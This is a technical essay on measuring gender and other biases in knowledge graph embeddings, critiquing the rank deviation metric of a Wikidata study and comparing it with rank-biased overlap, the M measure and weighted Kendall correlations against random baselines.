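The projection's length is proportional to the absolute value of (male − female) · o. If male and female have vectors of equal length, the cosine check also gives the sign of that product. For TransE, projection therefore ranks occupations exactly as the nudge score does with a dot product, or with a squared distance averaged over everyone. Du and colleagues argue that a projection borrowed from word embeddings may miss some of what TransE learns, because TransE is trained to predict links. The matching rankings partly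 answer this objection for these versions of TransE, because the nudge score uses the model's own score function.

For DistMult and ComplEx, a plain projection onto male − female generally doesn't rank occupations in the same order as the model's scores, because it ignores the relations. Suppose that male − female is (1, 1) and that the two relations together give the first position a weight of 2 and the second a weight of 0.1. Without the weights, an occupation at (0.2, 0.9) has a dot product of 1.1 with male − female, and one at (0.6, 0.1) has 0.7. With the weights, the values are 0.49 and 1.21, so the order reverses.

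Bourli presents the projection as simpler and quicker than the nudge score, since it doesn't use every person in the graph, and as better at reflecting how common an occupation is. On a Freebase subset, the projection's correlation with popularity in TransE was 0.58 for the occupations that leaned Catholic and 0.45 for those that leaned Jewish, compared with 0.00 and −0.16 for the nudge score. For nationality, though, the projection's correlations were only 0.11 and −0.32. The gaps between the two measures presumably come from her version of TransE, which uses an L1 or an unsquared straight-line distance, so the person's embedding doesn't cancel out of the nudge score. They are not a general difference, since the two measures can be the same up to a constant.

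In her part of Wikidata, the most male occupations under TransE were bishop, antiquarian, archbishop, flying ace and colonial administrator, and the most female were softball player, netballer, glamour model, Playboy Playmate and fashion model. Hardly any of these ranked near the top in the data. TransE's correlation between data bias and projection was −0.14 among male-biased occupations and −0.07 among female-biased ones. The correlations were 0.86 and 0.87 for TransH, which projects entities onto a separate plane for each relation before adding the relation's vector. Its most male occupations were association football player and politician, as in the data.

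Bourli attributes TransE's result to its trouble with relations that link one head to many tails. That may be right, but her data bias score was the difference of shares, which gives higher scores to common occupations. TransE's list consists largely of rare occupations held almost entirely by one sex, so a ratio of shares might have correlated better with its ranking.

The embedding preserved the direction of the bias more often than its size. Under TransE, 98% of the occupations that were female-biased in the data stayed female-biased in the embedding, and 75% of the male-biased ones stayed male-biased. But the average projection was 0.07 for male-biased occupations and 0.06 for neutral ones, so the length of the projection barely separated the two groups.

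### Measures based on fit and predictions

Du and colleagues compare how well TransE fits the men and the women who already have an occupation. Their group measure is the average squared distance for the women minus the average for the men, so a positive value means that the embedding places the men closer. On a Freebase subset, engineer scored 0.063 and nurse −0.098. Animator scored −0.017, on the female side, although it had 1,342 men and 235 women. This need not be a mistake, because the measure compares how well the embedding fits each group, not how many people are in it. It is closer to Das and Soni's accuracy-based definition of bias than to an association between an occupation and a gender.

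They also propose a measure for individuals, the change in fit from switching a person's recorded gender and retraining the embedding. Retraining for every person would take too long, so they approximate the result. Their formula is the nudge score for squared distance with an extra factor that shrinks the effect for people with many recorded facts. This seems sensible, since one changed fact should matter less for somebody with a hundred others. The nudge score, by contrast, moves everyone's vector after training, by a step that retraining might never produce.

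To check these measures, Du and colleagues compared them with the gender make-up of occupations in 2018 US census data. The correlation was 0.67 for the group measure. For the nudge score, it was 0.47 with a plain average over the people in an occupation and 0.59 when men and women had equal weight. Kraft and Usbeck found no other embedding bias measure that anyone had compared with such data, and they complain that the line between weak bias and random variation is mostly vague. The census results suggest that the scores reflect real differences between occupations. These results are less useful for deciding whether an embedding has changed the bias in its training data, because that data is the graph, not the US workforce.

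In *Towards Automatic Bias Detection in Knowledge Graphs*, Keidar, Zhong and colleagues (2021) look at predictions instead. They train a classifier, a separate program that guesses people's occupations from their vectors, and calculate two quantities for each occupation.

- **Demographic parity distance** is the gap between the share of men and the share of women whom the classifier assigns to the occupation.
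- **Predictive parity distance** is the gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognises people who really have the occupation. The paper calls this precision, but its formula is for what statisticians call recall.

Both measures ignore the sign of the gap. Keidar and colleagues add them up over all occupations to rank relations, such as gender and nationality, by how much bias they produce. On a Freebase subset, the total demographic parity distance was between 0.13 and 0.19 for gender and between 0.28 and 0.36 for nationality, depending on the algorithm.

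If the demographic parity distance kept its sign, its value for a single occupation would have the same form as the data bias score, a share of men minus a share of women. Das and colleagues rejected the measure partly because it depends more on bias in the underlying data than on the embedding. That objection is odd if the aim is to compare the two, because one could subtract the gap already in the data. Their other objection, that the result depends on the classifier and on the number of occupations, is stronger. Keidar and colleagues' classifier distinguished only the five most common occupations in the Freebase subset and labeled the rest "other", so it could not have ranked hundreds of occupations.

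A measure based on predictions, however, can be used with any link predictor. *Model-Agnostic Bias Measurement in Link Prediction* (Schwertmann, Kannan Ravi and de Melo, 2023) proposes a measure for all types of model, because earlier work had covered only knowledge graph embeddings and not the newer predictors built by fine-tuning Transformers, the neural networks behind language models.

### The scale of each score

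| Score | Unit | Possible values for one occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Data bias score | Share of people | −1 to 1 |
| Nudge score | Score function's own unit, times the step size | No fixed limits |
| Projection | Length of a vector | 0 to the length of the occupation's vector |
| Du and colleagues' group measure | Squared distance | No fixed limits |
| Demographic parity distance | Share of people | 0 to 1 |

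Like the scores it is calculated from, the nudge score has no fixed scale, and its size depends heavily on the length of the vectors. Keidar and colleagues calculated an overall nudge score for gender on the same Freebase subset with several algorithms, and got 1.566 for TransE, 0.208 for DistMult, 0.047 for ComplEx and 0.010 for RotatE, an algorithm that treats relations as rotations. But on their demographic parity measure, TransE had the lowest gender bias of the four. Kraft and Usbeck conclude that one should use the nudge score only to compare biases within one kind of embedding.

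The bias score's zero point is no more reliable than its size. A link predictor fills in a missing occupation by ranking the occupations against one another, so if a nudge towards male raised every occupation's score by 0.05, the prediction would not change, but every occupation would count as male-biased. Such a shift does not affect an occupation's position in the bias ranking.

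## Measuring rank deviation with reciprocal ranks

Since the data bias score and the nudge score have no common unit, Das and colleagues compare the positions that the two scores give to the same occupation, using a measure they call rank deviation. They take the top K occupations by data bias, look up each one's position in the embedding's ranking, and calculate

1/r₁ − 1/r₂

where r₁ is the occupation's position in the data ranking and r₂ its position in the embedding ranking. The rank deviation is the average of these K differences. In their main result K is 20.

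Here is a short invented pair of rankings, with K set to 3.

| Position | Data | Embedding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Footballer | Politician |
| 2 | Politician | Footballer |
| 3 | Engineer | Admiral |
| 4 | Priest | Engineer |
| 5 | Banker | Priest |
| 6 | Admiral | Banker |

Footballer falls from first to second and contributes 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. Politician rises from second to first and contributes 1/2 − 1 = −0.5. Engineer falls from third to fourth and contributes 1/3 − 1/4 = 0.083. The average of the three is 0.028.

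Das and colleagues use reciprocals so that changes near the top of a ranking count for more. Plain subtraction, r₁ − r₂, gives −1 both for a fall from 1 to 2 and for a fall from 100 to 101. With reciprocals, the first fall counts as 1/1 − 1/2 = 0.5 and the second as 1/100 − 1/101, or about 0.0001, so the first counts roughly 5,000 times as much.

The idea comes from research on search engines, where a common score is the reciprocal rank of the first relevant result. Researchers disagree about whether to average such scores. A fall from first to second place lowers the score by 0.5, and so does a fall from second place to the end of an infinitely long list. Some researchers have therefore proposed replacing these scores with "intervalized" versions, in which the steps are equal. Moffat (2022) argues against this, saying that the score represents how useful a list is to the searcher, and that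 usefulness can vary continuously. This defence is reasonable for search results, which people read from the top, but weaker for a ranking of occupations by maleness, which nobody reads through to find something. The best reason for giving the top of such a ranking more weight is probably that researchers report and discuss the top entries.

### Why the average is never negative

Rank deviation cannot be negative, although Das and colleagues interpret negative values as a sign that the data's top occupations rank higher in the embedding than in the data, and positive values as a sign that they rank lower.

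By definition, the top K occupations hold positions 1 to K in the data ranking. Their reciprocals add up to

H_K = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/K

In the embedding ranking, the same K occupations hold K different positions. No K different positions have reciprocals that add up to more than H_K, because positions 1 to K already have the largest reciprocals there are. So

rank deviation = (H_K − sum of the K values of 1/r₂) / K

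cannot fall below zero. One of the top occupations can rise, as politician does in the example, but only by pushing another one down. The values that Das and colleagues published are all positive, and no embedding of any data could have produced a negative one.

The average is also zero or more if we start from the embedding's top K and average 1/r₂ − 1/r₁. In the example, the embedding's top three are politician, footballer and admiral, which contribute 0.5, −0.5 and 1/3 − 1/6 = 0.167, for an average of 0.056. The embedding seems to have pushed the top occupations down when we start from the data, and the data seem to have done so when we start from the embedding. Both drops come from selecting the top occupations in one list and looking them up in the other. If the same hundred runners run two races, the twenty fastest in the first can't place better as a group in the second, and they will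 nearly always place worse.

### Changes within the top K

The data ranking enters the formula only through H_K, which is the same for all data, and through the choice of the K occupations. The result doesn't depend on which of these occupations holds which position in the embedding.

The rank deviation is therefore zero whenever the same K occupations fill the top K places of both lists, in any order. An embedding that exactly reversed the data's top 20 would score zero, just like one that reproduced it. If footballer and politician swap first and second place, their contributions of 0.5 and −0.5 cancel. The measure misses this swap even though Das and colleagues give a fall from first to second as their reason for using reciprocals.

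Moffat, Mackenzie and colleagues (2025), in *A Flexible Resource for Top-Weighted Comparisons Between Sets and Rankings*, separate measures that compare two rankings from measures that compare a ranking with an unordered set. Checking a search engine's results against a set of relevant documents is a comparison with a set, since those documents have no order. Rank deviation is also a comparison with a set, even though it looks like a comparison of two rankings. The data supply only a set of K occupations, and rank deviation measures how near the top an embedding keeps them. It does not measure whether the embedding has changed their order.

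### The upper limit and the weight of first place

For K = 20, H_K is 3.598, so the rank deviation cannot exceed 3.598/20 = 0.180. It approaches that limit if all twenty occupations fall far down a long list.

First place accounts for 1/3.598 of the limit, or 28%, and the first three places together account for 51%, so a single occupation can have a large effect. If one of the twenty reaches first place in the embedding instead of landing far down, the deviation drops by about 0.05. A newcomer to the top 20 can raise it by about as much. If the embedding copies the data ranking except that it moves an occupation from outside the top 20 into first place, shifting everything above its old position down by one, the deviation is 0.048. If the newcomer enters at 20th place instead, the deviation is 0.0001.

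This can produce odd comparisons. For example, one embedding of a list of 1,886 occupations might put one of the data's top 20 in first place and the other nineteen at the very bottom. A second embedding might put all twenty in places 21 to 40, which is still about the top 2% of the list. The rank deviation is 0.129 for the first embedding and 0.146 for the second, so the first counts as closer to the data, but few people would agree that it preserved more of the bias. Any measure that weights the top this heavily has some of the same problem, with or without the cancelling.

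The upper limit also depends on K, so values for different K are not comparable. The limit is 0.457 for K = 5, 0.293 for K = 10 and 0.090 for K = 50. If K covers the entire list, the deviation is zero however much the two rankings differ, because both then have the same items in their top K.

### The random baseline

To judge whether a deviation of, say, 0.15 is large, one needs to know what value an unrelated ranking would give. Suppose that someone shuffles the embedding's list of N occupations at random. Each occupation is equally likely to land in any of the N positions, so its reciprocal rank averages

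(1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/N) / N = H_N/N

The data part of the formula stays at H_K/K. The random baseline is the difference:

random baseline = H_K/K − H_N/N

The lists that Das and colleagues compare range from 100 occupations for Kenya to 1,886 for the United States. For K = 20, the baseline is 0.180 − 0.052 = 0.128 for Kenya and 0.180 − 0.004 = 0.176 for the United States. The table adds India and the highest value that each list allows, also for K = 20.

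| List | Occupations (N) | Random baseline | Highest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 100 | 0.128 | 0.169 |
| India | 430 | 0.164 | 0.178 |
| United States | 1,886 | 0.176 | 0.179 |

A deviation of 0.15 would thus be above the baseline in Kenya but below it in the United States. For Kenya, the embedding would rank the data's top occupations lower than a typical shuffled list would, while for the United States it would keep some of them nearer the top.

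Das and colleagues treat a larger deviation as stronger evidence that the embedding has altered the bias. But longer lists give larger deviations even when the second ranking is random. For the United States, an embedding bias score that contained no information about gender would produce a deviation of about 0.176. This baseline is 98% of the highest possible value, so the measure can barely distinguish a ranking unrelated to the data from one that reverses the data's ranking. Noise alone would be expected to produce a deviation near the baseline, so such a value can't be evidence that the algorithm added a specific bias.

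Dividing by the baseline makes the lists more comparable. The quantity

1 − rank deviation / random baseline

is 1 when both lists have the same top K and averages 0 for a shuffled list. A deviation of 0.15 becomes −0.17 for Kenya and 0.15 for the United States. This corrects for the length of the list, though the order within the top K still plays no part.

Single shuffles also vary around the average, with a standard deviation of about 0.023 for a list of 100 and 0.0065 for a list of 1,886. The distribution is skewed because the measure gives first place so much weight. In a list of 100, one shuffle in five puts one of the data's top 20 items in first place, which lowers the deviation by about 0.05. In a list of 1,886, only about one shuffle in 94 does so, and most of the others end up slightly above the average. To test whether a deviation differs from chance, a researcher would do better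 to shuffle the list a few thousand times than to rely on the standard deviation.

### Absolute differences and the M measure

The simplest fix is to average the absolute differences, |1/r₁ − 1/r₂|, so that rises and falls no longer cancel. In the invented pair, the three contributions are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.083, and the average increases from 0.028 to 0.361. An embedding that reversed the data's top 20 would score 0.226 instead of zero.

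However, that figure shows a remaining flaw. The absolute version averages 0.177 when a list of 1,886 occupations is shuffled, so it counts reversing the top 20 as a bigger change than scattering them at random. This happens because it averages over only the data's top 20 and leaves out the twenty occupations that replace them.

Bar-Ilan, Mat-Hassan and Levene, in *Methods for comparing rankings of search engine results*, had already proposed a measure that includes the newcomers. They compared the daily top ten results of Google, Yahoo and other search engines in late 2004 and early 2005, and found the existing measures unsatisfactory. One was Spearman's footrule, the sum of the differences in rank, which they computed after removing every page that only one engine listed and renumbering the rest. If two engines share only two pages, which one engine ranks first and second and the other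 ninth and tenth, the footrule shows perfect agreement. A variant ranks each missing page 11th, but its value depends mostly on how many pages the lists share. When two lists share only their top five pages, the variant gives 0.727 if those pages are in the same order and 0.618 if they are in reverse order.

Their own measure, M, starts from a total of three sums:

- for pages in both top tens, |1/r₁ − 1/r₂|
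- for pages only in the first, 1/r₁ − 1/11
- for pages only in the second, 1/r₂ − 1/11

A page missing from a top ten could be in 11th place at best, so the measure uses 1/11 as its reciprocal rank. M is 1 minus the total divided by 4.03975, so identical lists give M = 1. If two top tens differ only in their first page, M is 0.550, and if they differ only in their last page, it is 0.996. For the two engines that share two pages, M is 0.015 if one engine ranks them first and second and the other ranks them ninth and tenth, and 0.653 if both rank them first and second.

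The divisor, 4.03975, is the total for two top-ten lists with no pages in common, so M is zero for such lists. Bar-Ilan and colleagues mistakenly write that they chose it to make M zero for the same ten pages in opposite order, which gives an M of about 0.19. Their divisor is arguably better than the one they describe, because replacing every page is a bigger change than reversing the order of the same pages.

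For other values of K, K + 1 replaces 11 and the divisor becomes 2(H_K − K/(K + 1)). For the top three of the invented pair, footballer and politician each add 0.5. Engineer, which drops out, adds 1/3 − 1/4 = 0.083, and admiral, which enters, adds the same. The total is 1.167 and the divisor is 2.167, so M is 1 − 1.167/2.167 = 0.46.

Complete rankings have no missing items, so we don't need to assume positions for them. Tan and Clarke (2014), in *A Family of Rank Similarity Measures based on Maximized Effectiveness Difference*, offer a way to compare whole lists. They start from measures that score a list of search results once somebody has decided which results are relevant. To compare two lists without such decisions, they find the choice of relevant results that makes the lists' scores differ most, and use that difference as the distance between the lists.

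Rank deviation fits this scheme, with the data's top K as the "relevant" items. Each list's score is the sum of those items' reciprocal ranks, and the deviation is the difference between the two scores, divided by K. The difference between the scores is largest when the relevant items include every occupation that falls and none that rises. In the invented pair, those are footballer (0.5), engineer (0.083), priest (0.05) and banker (0.033), for a total of 0.667. The largest difference is always half the sum of the absolute differences in reciprocal rank over the whole list, because the rises and falls must balance. Unlike rank deviation, it is zero only if the two rankings are identical.

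### Rank-biased overlap

A fixed K creates a cliff, with full attention to the 20th occupation and none to the 21st. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, avoid this with rank-biased overlap (RBO), which compares the lists at every depth. At depth d, one counts the items that the two top-d lists have in common and divides by d. Calling this agreement A_d,

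RBO = (1 − p)(A₁ + pA₂ + p²A₃ + ...)

where p, the persistence, is a number between 0 and 1 that the researcher chooses. Identical rankings give 1 and rankings with no items in common give 0.

The weights come from a simple model in which a reader starts at the top of a list and, after each item, continues with probability p or stops. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, note that this reader gets through 5 items on average when p is 0.8, 10 when it is 0.9 and 20 when it is 0.95. A p of 0.95 is therefore roughly comparable to K = 20, except that the weights decrease gradually instead of dropping to zero after item 20.

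In the invented pair, the top entries differ, so A₁ is 0. The top two entries are the same occupations in both rankings, so A₂ is 1. The later agreements are 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and 1. The RBO is 0.84 with p = 0.9 and 0.44 with p = 0.5. The values differ so much because the swap of footballer and politician affects only depth 1, which has a weight of 0.1 when p = 0.9 and 0.5 when p = 0.5. With p = 0.9, 59% of the weight is also on depths of six and beyond, where two rankings of the same six occupations must agree, so a value of p that suits long lists is far too high for short ones.

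Search engines return only the start of their rankings, so users of RBO usually have to assume something about the rest. The most common version assumes that the agreement at the last observed depth, k, continues at all later depths, which adds that agreement times p^k to the score. Rankings of the same occupations from data and from an embedding are complete, so the agreement reaches 1 at the end of the list and stays there.

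RBO needs a random baseline too. Dragnev (2024), in *Average Rank-Biased Overlap between independent rankings*, ran simulations to establish reference values for different values of p, list lengths and shares of items in common. For two complete rankings of the same N items, simple arithmetic is enough. At depth d, two unrelated lists have an average agreement of d/N, and the weighted sum comes to

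(1 − pᴺ) / (N(1 − p))

With p = 0.95, this baseline is 0.20 for 100 occupations and 0.011 for 1,886. The baseline for a long list is therefore close to the bottom of the scale, which leaves nearly all of the scale for real agreement. Rank deviation is the opposite, with its baseline very close to the value for complete disagreement.

Ties complicate all these measures. In a small country, several occupations may each have two men and one woman, which gives them equal data bias scores. Webber and colleagues treat tied items as sharing a position. Corsi and Urbano prefer the usual view in statistics, in which a tie means that we don't know which item comes first. When one list serves as the reference, they recommend averaging over every possible order of the tied items, which suits a comparison that uses the data as the reference. In their tests on web search results, breaking ties by document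 ID instead of at random changed the RBO enough to show at the usual two decimal places in 10% of comparisons.

Rank deviation doesn't depend on the order within the top K, so ties there don't affect it. A tie between the 20th and 21st occupations does matter, because it makes the choice of the top 20 arbitrary.

### Weighted rank correlations

Kendall's tau, one of the oldest ways to compare rankings, is the number of pairs of items that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and 0 on average for unrelated ones. In the two invented rankings, 11 of the 15 pairs of occupations are in the same order and 4 are in opposite orders, so tau is 7/15 = 0.47.

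Kendall's tau counts every pair of items equally, so in a long list the unimportant items dominate. *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties* (Vigna, 2014) shows how misleading this can be, using rankings of the roughly four million pages of the English Wikipedia by several measures of importance. Ranking by the number of links to a page and ranking by PageRank, which gives more weight to links from important pages, produced nearly the same top 20, starting with "United States", yet tau was only 0.75. Tau was 0.92 for two related measures, closeness and harmonic centrality, even though closeness put obscure pages such as "Kharqan Rural District" at the top and harmonic centrality put "United States" first.

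He solves this by weighting each pair of items by the sum of their reciprocal ranks, so a pair in first and second place has a weight of 1 + 1/2, and a pair in 100th and 101st place has a weight of about 0.02. He calculates the correlation twice, using the ranks from one list and then the other to set the weights, and averages the results. With this weighting, the correlation between link counts and PageRank rose to 0.95, and the correlation between closeness and harmonic centrality fell to 0.28. For the invented pair of lists, the two correlations are 0.55 and 0.49, which average 0.52.

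Vigna also tried weights that fall more slowly or more steeply than reciprocals. Logarithmic weights gave almost the same results as no weights. With inverse-square weights, the correlations between all the sensible measures rounded to 1.00, so they no longer showed any differences. Reciprocal weights lie between these extremes, which gives some support to Das and colleagues' choice of them. The problem with their measure comes from letting rises and falls cancel.

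Adding weights, however, can move the average coefficient for unrelated rankings away from zero. In *Standardization of Weighted Ranking Correlation Coefficients*, Lombardo (2025) compared a ranking of films by their average ratings with a random ordering of the same films. The ordinary Kendall coefficient was 0.018, but a version with reciprocal weights gave −0.275, which suggests a clear negative relationship. That version gives a film a high weight if it is near the top of either list. When the rankings are unrelated, a film near the top of one list is usually somewhere in the middle of the other. Two films near the top of different lists therefore usually appear in opposite orders, and the pair counts heavily. Lombardo proposes a correction that rescales the coefficient so that random rankings average zero, and it changes −0.275 to 0.001.

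Vigna's version does not need the correction if there are no ties, because its average over random rankings is exactly zero. Each of its halves takes its weights from only one list. Reversing the other list changes the sign of that half but not its weights, so every random ranking that gives a positive value is matched by one with the equal negative value.

### Comparing the measures on the same pair

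The table shows each measure's value for the six invented occupations and the average it would have if the second list were in random order. The last column rescales the values so that a random order averages 0 and identical lists give 1.

| Measure | Value | Random average | Value for identical lists | Common scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank deviation, K = 3 | 0.028 | 0.203 | 0 | 0.86 |
| Absolute version, K = 3 | 0.361 | 0.351 | 0 | −0.03 |
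| M, top three | 0.46 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.24 |
| RBO, p = 0.9 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 1 | 0.28 |
| RBO, p = 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.16 |
| Vigna's weighted Kendall | 0.52 | 0 | 1 | 0.52 |

The embedding has almost completely preserved the data ranking according to rank deviation, even though no item has the same position in both lists. It has done no better than chance according to the absolute version. Nearly all of the difference between the two measures comes from the swap at the top, which adds nothing to the rank deviation but makes up 92% of the absolute total. In a list of 1,886 occupations with K = 20, the same swap would add only 0.05 to the absolute version, compared with a random average of 0.177, so it would no longer determine the result.

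The raw values can also make agreement look stronger than it is. Random orders of six items have an average RBO of 0.78, so an RBO of 0.84 is only 0.06 above the average expected by chance.

Vigna's correlation seems the most useful of these measures for comparing complete rankings of the same occupations. It reflects changes of order anywhere in the list, gives more weight to those at the top, and distinguishes an unrelated ranking from a reversed one. RBO is a good choice when only the top of the list matters, provided it is reported with its random baseline. Rank deviation, also reported with its baseline, suits the narrower task of checking how many of the data's leading occupations stay near the top.

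## The Wikidata study: design, results and a second reading

Das and colleagues predicted that if an embedding algorithm adds bias, the bias in the embeddings should differ from the bias in the data. They found that the embeddings ranked occupations very differently from the data, and concluded that the algorithms had added bias. This conclusion doesn't follow from the prediction, because a ranking can also change for other reasons. The size of the change is also unclear, because they never compare their figures with what chance would produce. The lead author's doctoral thesis, *Collaborative Challenges in Wikipedia and Wikidata* (Das, 2025), repeats the tables and the conclusion, also without a comparison to chance. Anyone could make the comparison from the published figures.

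### Thirteen places, one graph

The researchers started with a full copy of Wikidata containing 1.32 billion triples about 93 million entities. They used citizenship to select people from twelve countries and from "Arabia", their term for all the countries of the Arabian Peninsula. For each person they collected every triple with that person as head, so the data include birthplaces and employers as well as gender and occupation. They included an occupation for a place only if at least one man and one woman there had it.

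They then merged the thirteen collections into a joint graph of 22,254,967 triples, 2,228,594 entities and 894 relations, and trained each algorithm on it. So the study has thirteen data rankings for each gender but only one set of vectors per algorithm. The United States, France, Germany and the United Kingdom supply 71% of the people (counting dual citizens twice), and Kenya supplies 0.2%. Kenya's data ranking depends on 3,220 Kenyans, while the vector for "politician" depends on politicians from all thirteen places. The two rankings for Kenya could therefore differ simply because Kenya differs from the rest of the graph.

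Each vector has 100 numbers. Das and colleagues trained TransE, with the L1 distance, on ten corrupted triples for every true one, and ComplEx on three. Fisher and colleagues, whose bias score the study uses, trained with vectors of 200 numbers and a thousand corrupted triples. Das and colleagues kept the number of corrupted triples low because their graph was so large, but this means that some of the differences between TransE and ComplEx could come from the training settings.

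To check the embeddings, the researchers held 10,000 true triples out of training, mixed each with 50 corrupted versions, and ranked the 51 by score. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank of the true triple and how often it ranked near the top. The last row shows the results expected from random guessing.

| Embedding | Mean reciprocal rank | In top 5 | In top 10 | In top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
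| TransE | 0.683 | 79% | 84% | 88% |
| ComplEx | 0.774 | 94% | 98% | 99% |
| Random guessing | 0.089 | 10% | 20% | 39% |

Both embeddings clearly learned a lot about the graph. However, the test covers all the relations together, so we can't tell from it how well either embedding predicts occupations. The figures are averages over three trials. Each trial drew new test triples without retraining the embeddings, so the trials don't measure how much the vectors would change in another training run.

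An appendix adds DistMult, which did much worse, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.23. DistMult is not a generally weak algorithm. The researchers trained their embeddings with the software library AmpliGraph, whose *Performance* page gives TransE and DistMult the same mean reciprocal rank, 0.31, on a subset of Freebase. That test was harder than the study's, since the true triple's average rank was about 200, which would be impossible with the study's 50 competitors. On a second benchmark, built from the dictionary database WordNet, DistMult scored 0.47 and TransE 0.22. The study's DistMult embedding was probably badly trained, so its rankings deserve little weight.

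### The published deviations

The table lists all 52 rank deviations for K = 20, separately for male and female bias, with places ordered by number of occupations. The random baseline in the last column is not from the study.

| Place | People | Occupations | TransE, male | TransE, female | ComplEx, male | ComplEx, female | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 3,220 | 100 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.128 |
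| Arabia | 10,304 | 200 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.150 |
| South Africa | 14,535 | 290 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.158 |
| Argentina | 34,770 | 420 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.164 |
| India | 55,083 | 430 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.164 |
| Brazil | 69,908 | 527 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.167 |
| Russia | 55,548 | 676 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.169 |
| Japan | 152,003 | 683 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.169 |
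| Australia | 52,172 | 746 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.170 |
| United Kingdom | 156,601 | 1,153 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.173 |
| Germany | 242,894 | 1,183 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.173 |
| France | 259,067 | 1,272 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.174 |
| United States | 426,281 | 1,886 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.176 |

Das and colleagues took the positive sign of these figures, their similarity almost everywhere and their size as evidence that the algorithms had altered the data's bias.

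The formula guarantees that the deviations are positive, and any set of rankings with weak agreement would produce similar values, between about 0.10 and 0.18. This is because the highest possible value for these lists is between 0.169 and 0.179, and most of the random baselines are just below that. Only the size of the deviations relative to the baseline is informative.

The baselines assume that the ranked list contains the published number of occupations and that the embedding ranks come from the whole list. For Kenya, another result in the study supports both assumptions. Das and colleagues also compared TransE's top 80 with ComplEx's using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of occupations on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The similarity was 0.63 for the most female occupations in Kenya. If each list had its full 80 entries, they must have shared 62, because no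 other whole number gives 0.63. The two lists then contain 98 different occupations, so the rankings covered nearly all of Kenya's 100.

The rank deviations are described less clearly, because the lists are said to be "truncated" at the top 20. If occupations outside the embedding's top 20 counted as zero, the baseline would rise to 0.144 for Kenya and 0.178 for the United States, and the published deviations would compare slightly better with chance. Only the study's code could show which method the researchers used.

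### Which deviations differ from chance

Of the 52 deviations, 47 are below the baseline. They average 0.13, compared with 0.16 for random lists. So the embeddings usually kept the data's leading occupations nearer the top than chance would, though not by much. The study presents the deviations as evidence that the algorithms change the biases in the data, but they are also evidence that some of the bias carries over into the embeddings.

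The next table rescales the deviations by the baseline, so that 0 means chance and 1 means an unchanged top 20. Because the study's figures are rounded to two decimals, each value could be off by up to 0.04.

| Place | TransE, male | TransE, female | ComplEx, male | ComplEx, female |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| Arabia | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| India | −0.03 | 0.21 | −0.03 | 0.39 |
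| United States | −0.03 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.20 |

The results no longer look similar across the thirteen places. They range from −0.04 to 0.48, and both extremes come from Germany under TransE. For the most male German occupations, TransE's ranking agreed with the data slightly less than a shuffled list would on average (−0.04). For the most female ones, it tied with the United Kingdom's as the best match in the study (0.48). ComplEx showed the reverse pattern in Germany, with 0.37 for male occupations and 0.02 for female ones. A general tendency of either algorithm to distort the data wouldn't produce these results.

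How unusual a value is depends on both its distance from zero and the length of the list. By a rough calculation, about one random shuffle in thirty would match Kenya's 0.45, and about one in fifteen would match its 0.38. Kenya's other two results are unremarkable, since one shuffle in five would match the 0.22 and one in three would match the 0.06. None of Arabia's results stands out, as even the 0.27 would turn up in about one shuffle in twelve, because in a list of 200 there is a 10% chance that one of the data's top 20 lands in first place.

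The contrast between the male and female results is clearest for India. Both male rankings seem to match the data about as well as a shuffled list would, but fewer than one shuffle in a hundred would match it as well as ComplEx's ranking of the most female occupations. Since the male and female rankings are two ends of the same list, ComplEx seems to have preserved the data's ranking only at the female end.

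In the American results, a deviation of 0.16 is close to the baseline of 0.176, but only about one random shuffle in 25 would give a deviation that low, and only about one in 90 would give one as low as 0.14. So three of the four American results probably reflect some real agreement, though it may be slight. The deviation would be 0.16 if just one of the data's top 20 occupations came third in the embedding and the other nineteen landed at random among the remaining 1,885 places.

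Because of how the measure weights first place, the deviation cannot exceed 0.13 if any of the data's top 20 occupations comes first in the embedding. It was 0.14 or more in 25 of the 52 comparisons, so in those 25 the embedding's most biased occupation was not among the data's top 20. These include ten of TransE's thirteen male lists. For Germany and the United States, which had the highest deviations in the study at 0.18, none of the data's twenty most male occupations reached TransE's top ten.

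The change is drastic in the sense that nobody could have guessed the data's list from TransE's top ten. But a random order would also leave all twenty occupations out of the top ten about 90% of the time in the American list and 84% of the time in the German one. These results show that TransE's male ranking did not preserve the top of the data's ranking. They don't show that TransE moved occupations in a particular direction, as a bias of its own would be expected to do.

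### Overlap between TransE and ComplEx

Das and colleagues also asked whether the two algorithms introduce the same bias. They compared the top 20, 50 and 80 occupations from each algorithm, found "very little overlap", and concluded that each algorithm has its own biases. They singled out France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States for exceptionally low overlap, and Arabia, Kenya and South Africa for relatively high overlap.

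Here chance matters even more. Two random lists of K occupations, drawn from the same N, share K²/N of them on average, which gives a Jaccard similarity of about

K / (2N − K)

For the top 80 in Kenya, the similarity expected by chance is 80/120 = 0.67. The similarity could not have been below 0.60, because two lists of 80 drawn from the same 100 occupations must share at least 60. The next table compares the published values with chance.

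| Place | Top 20: chance | Male | Female | Top 80: chance | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Arabia | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
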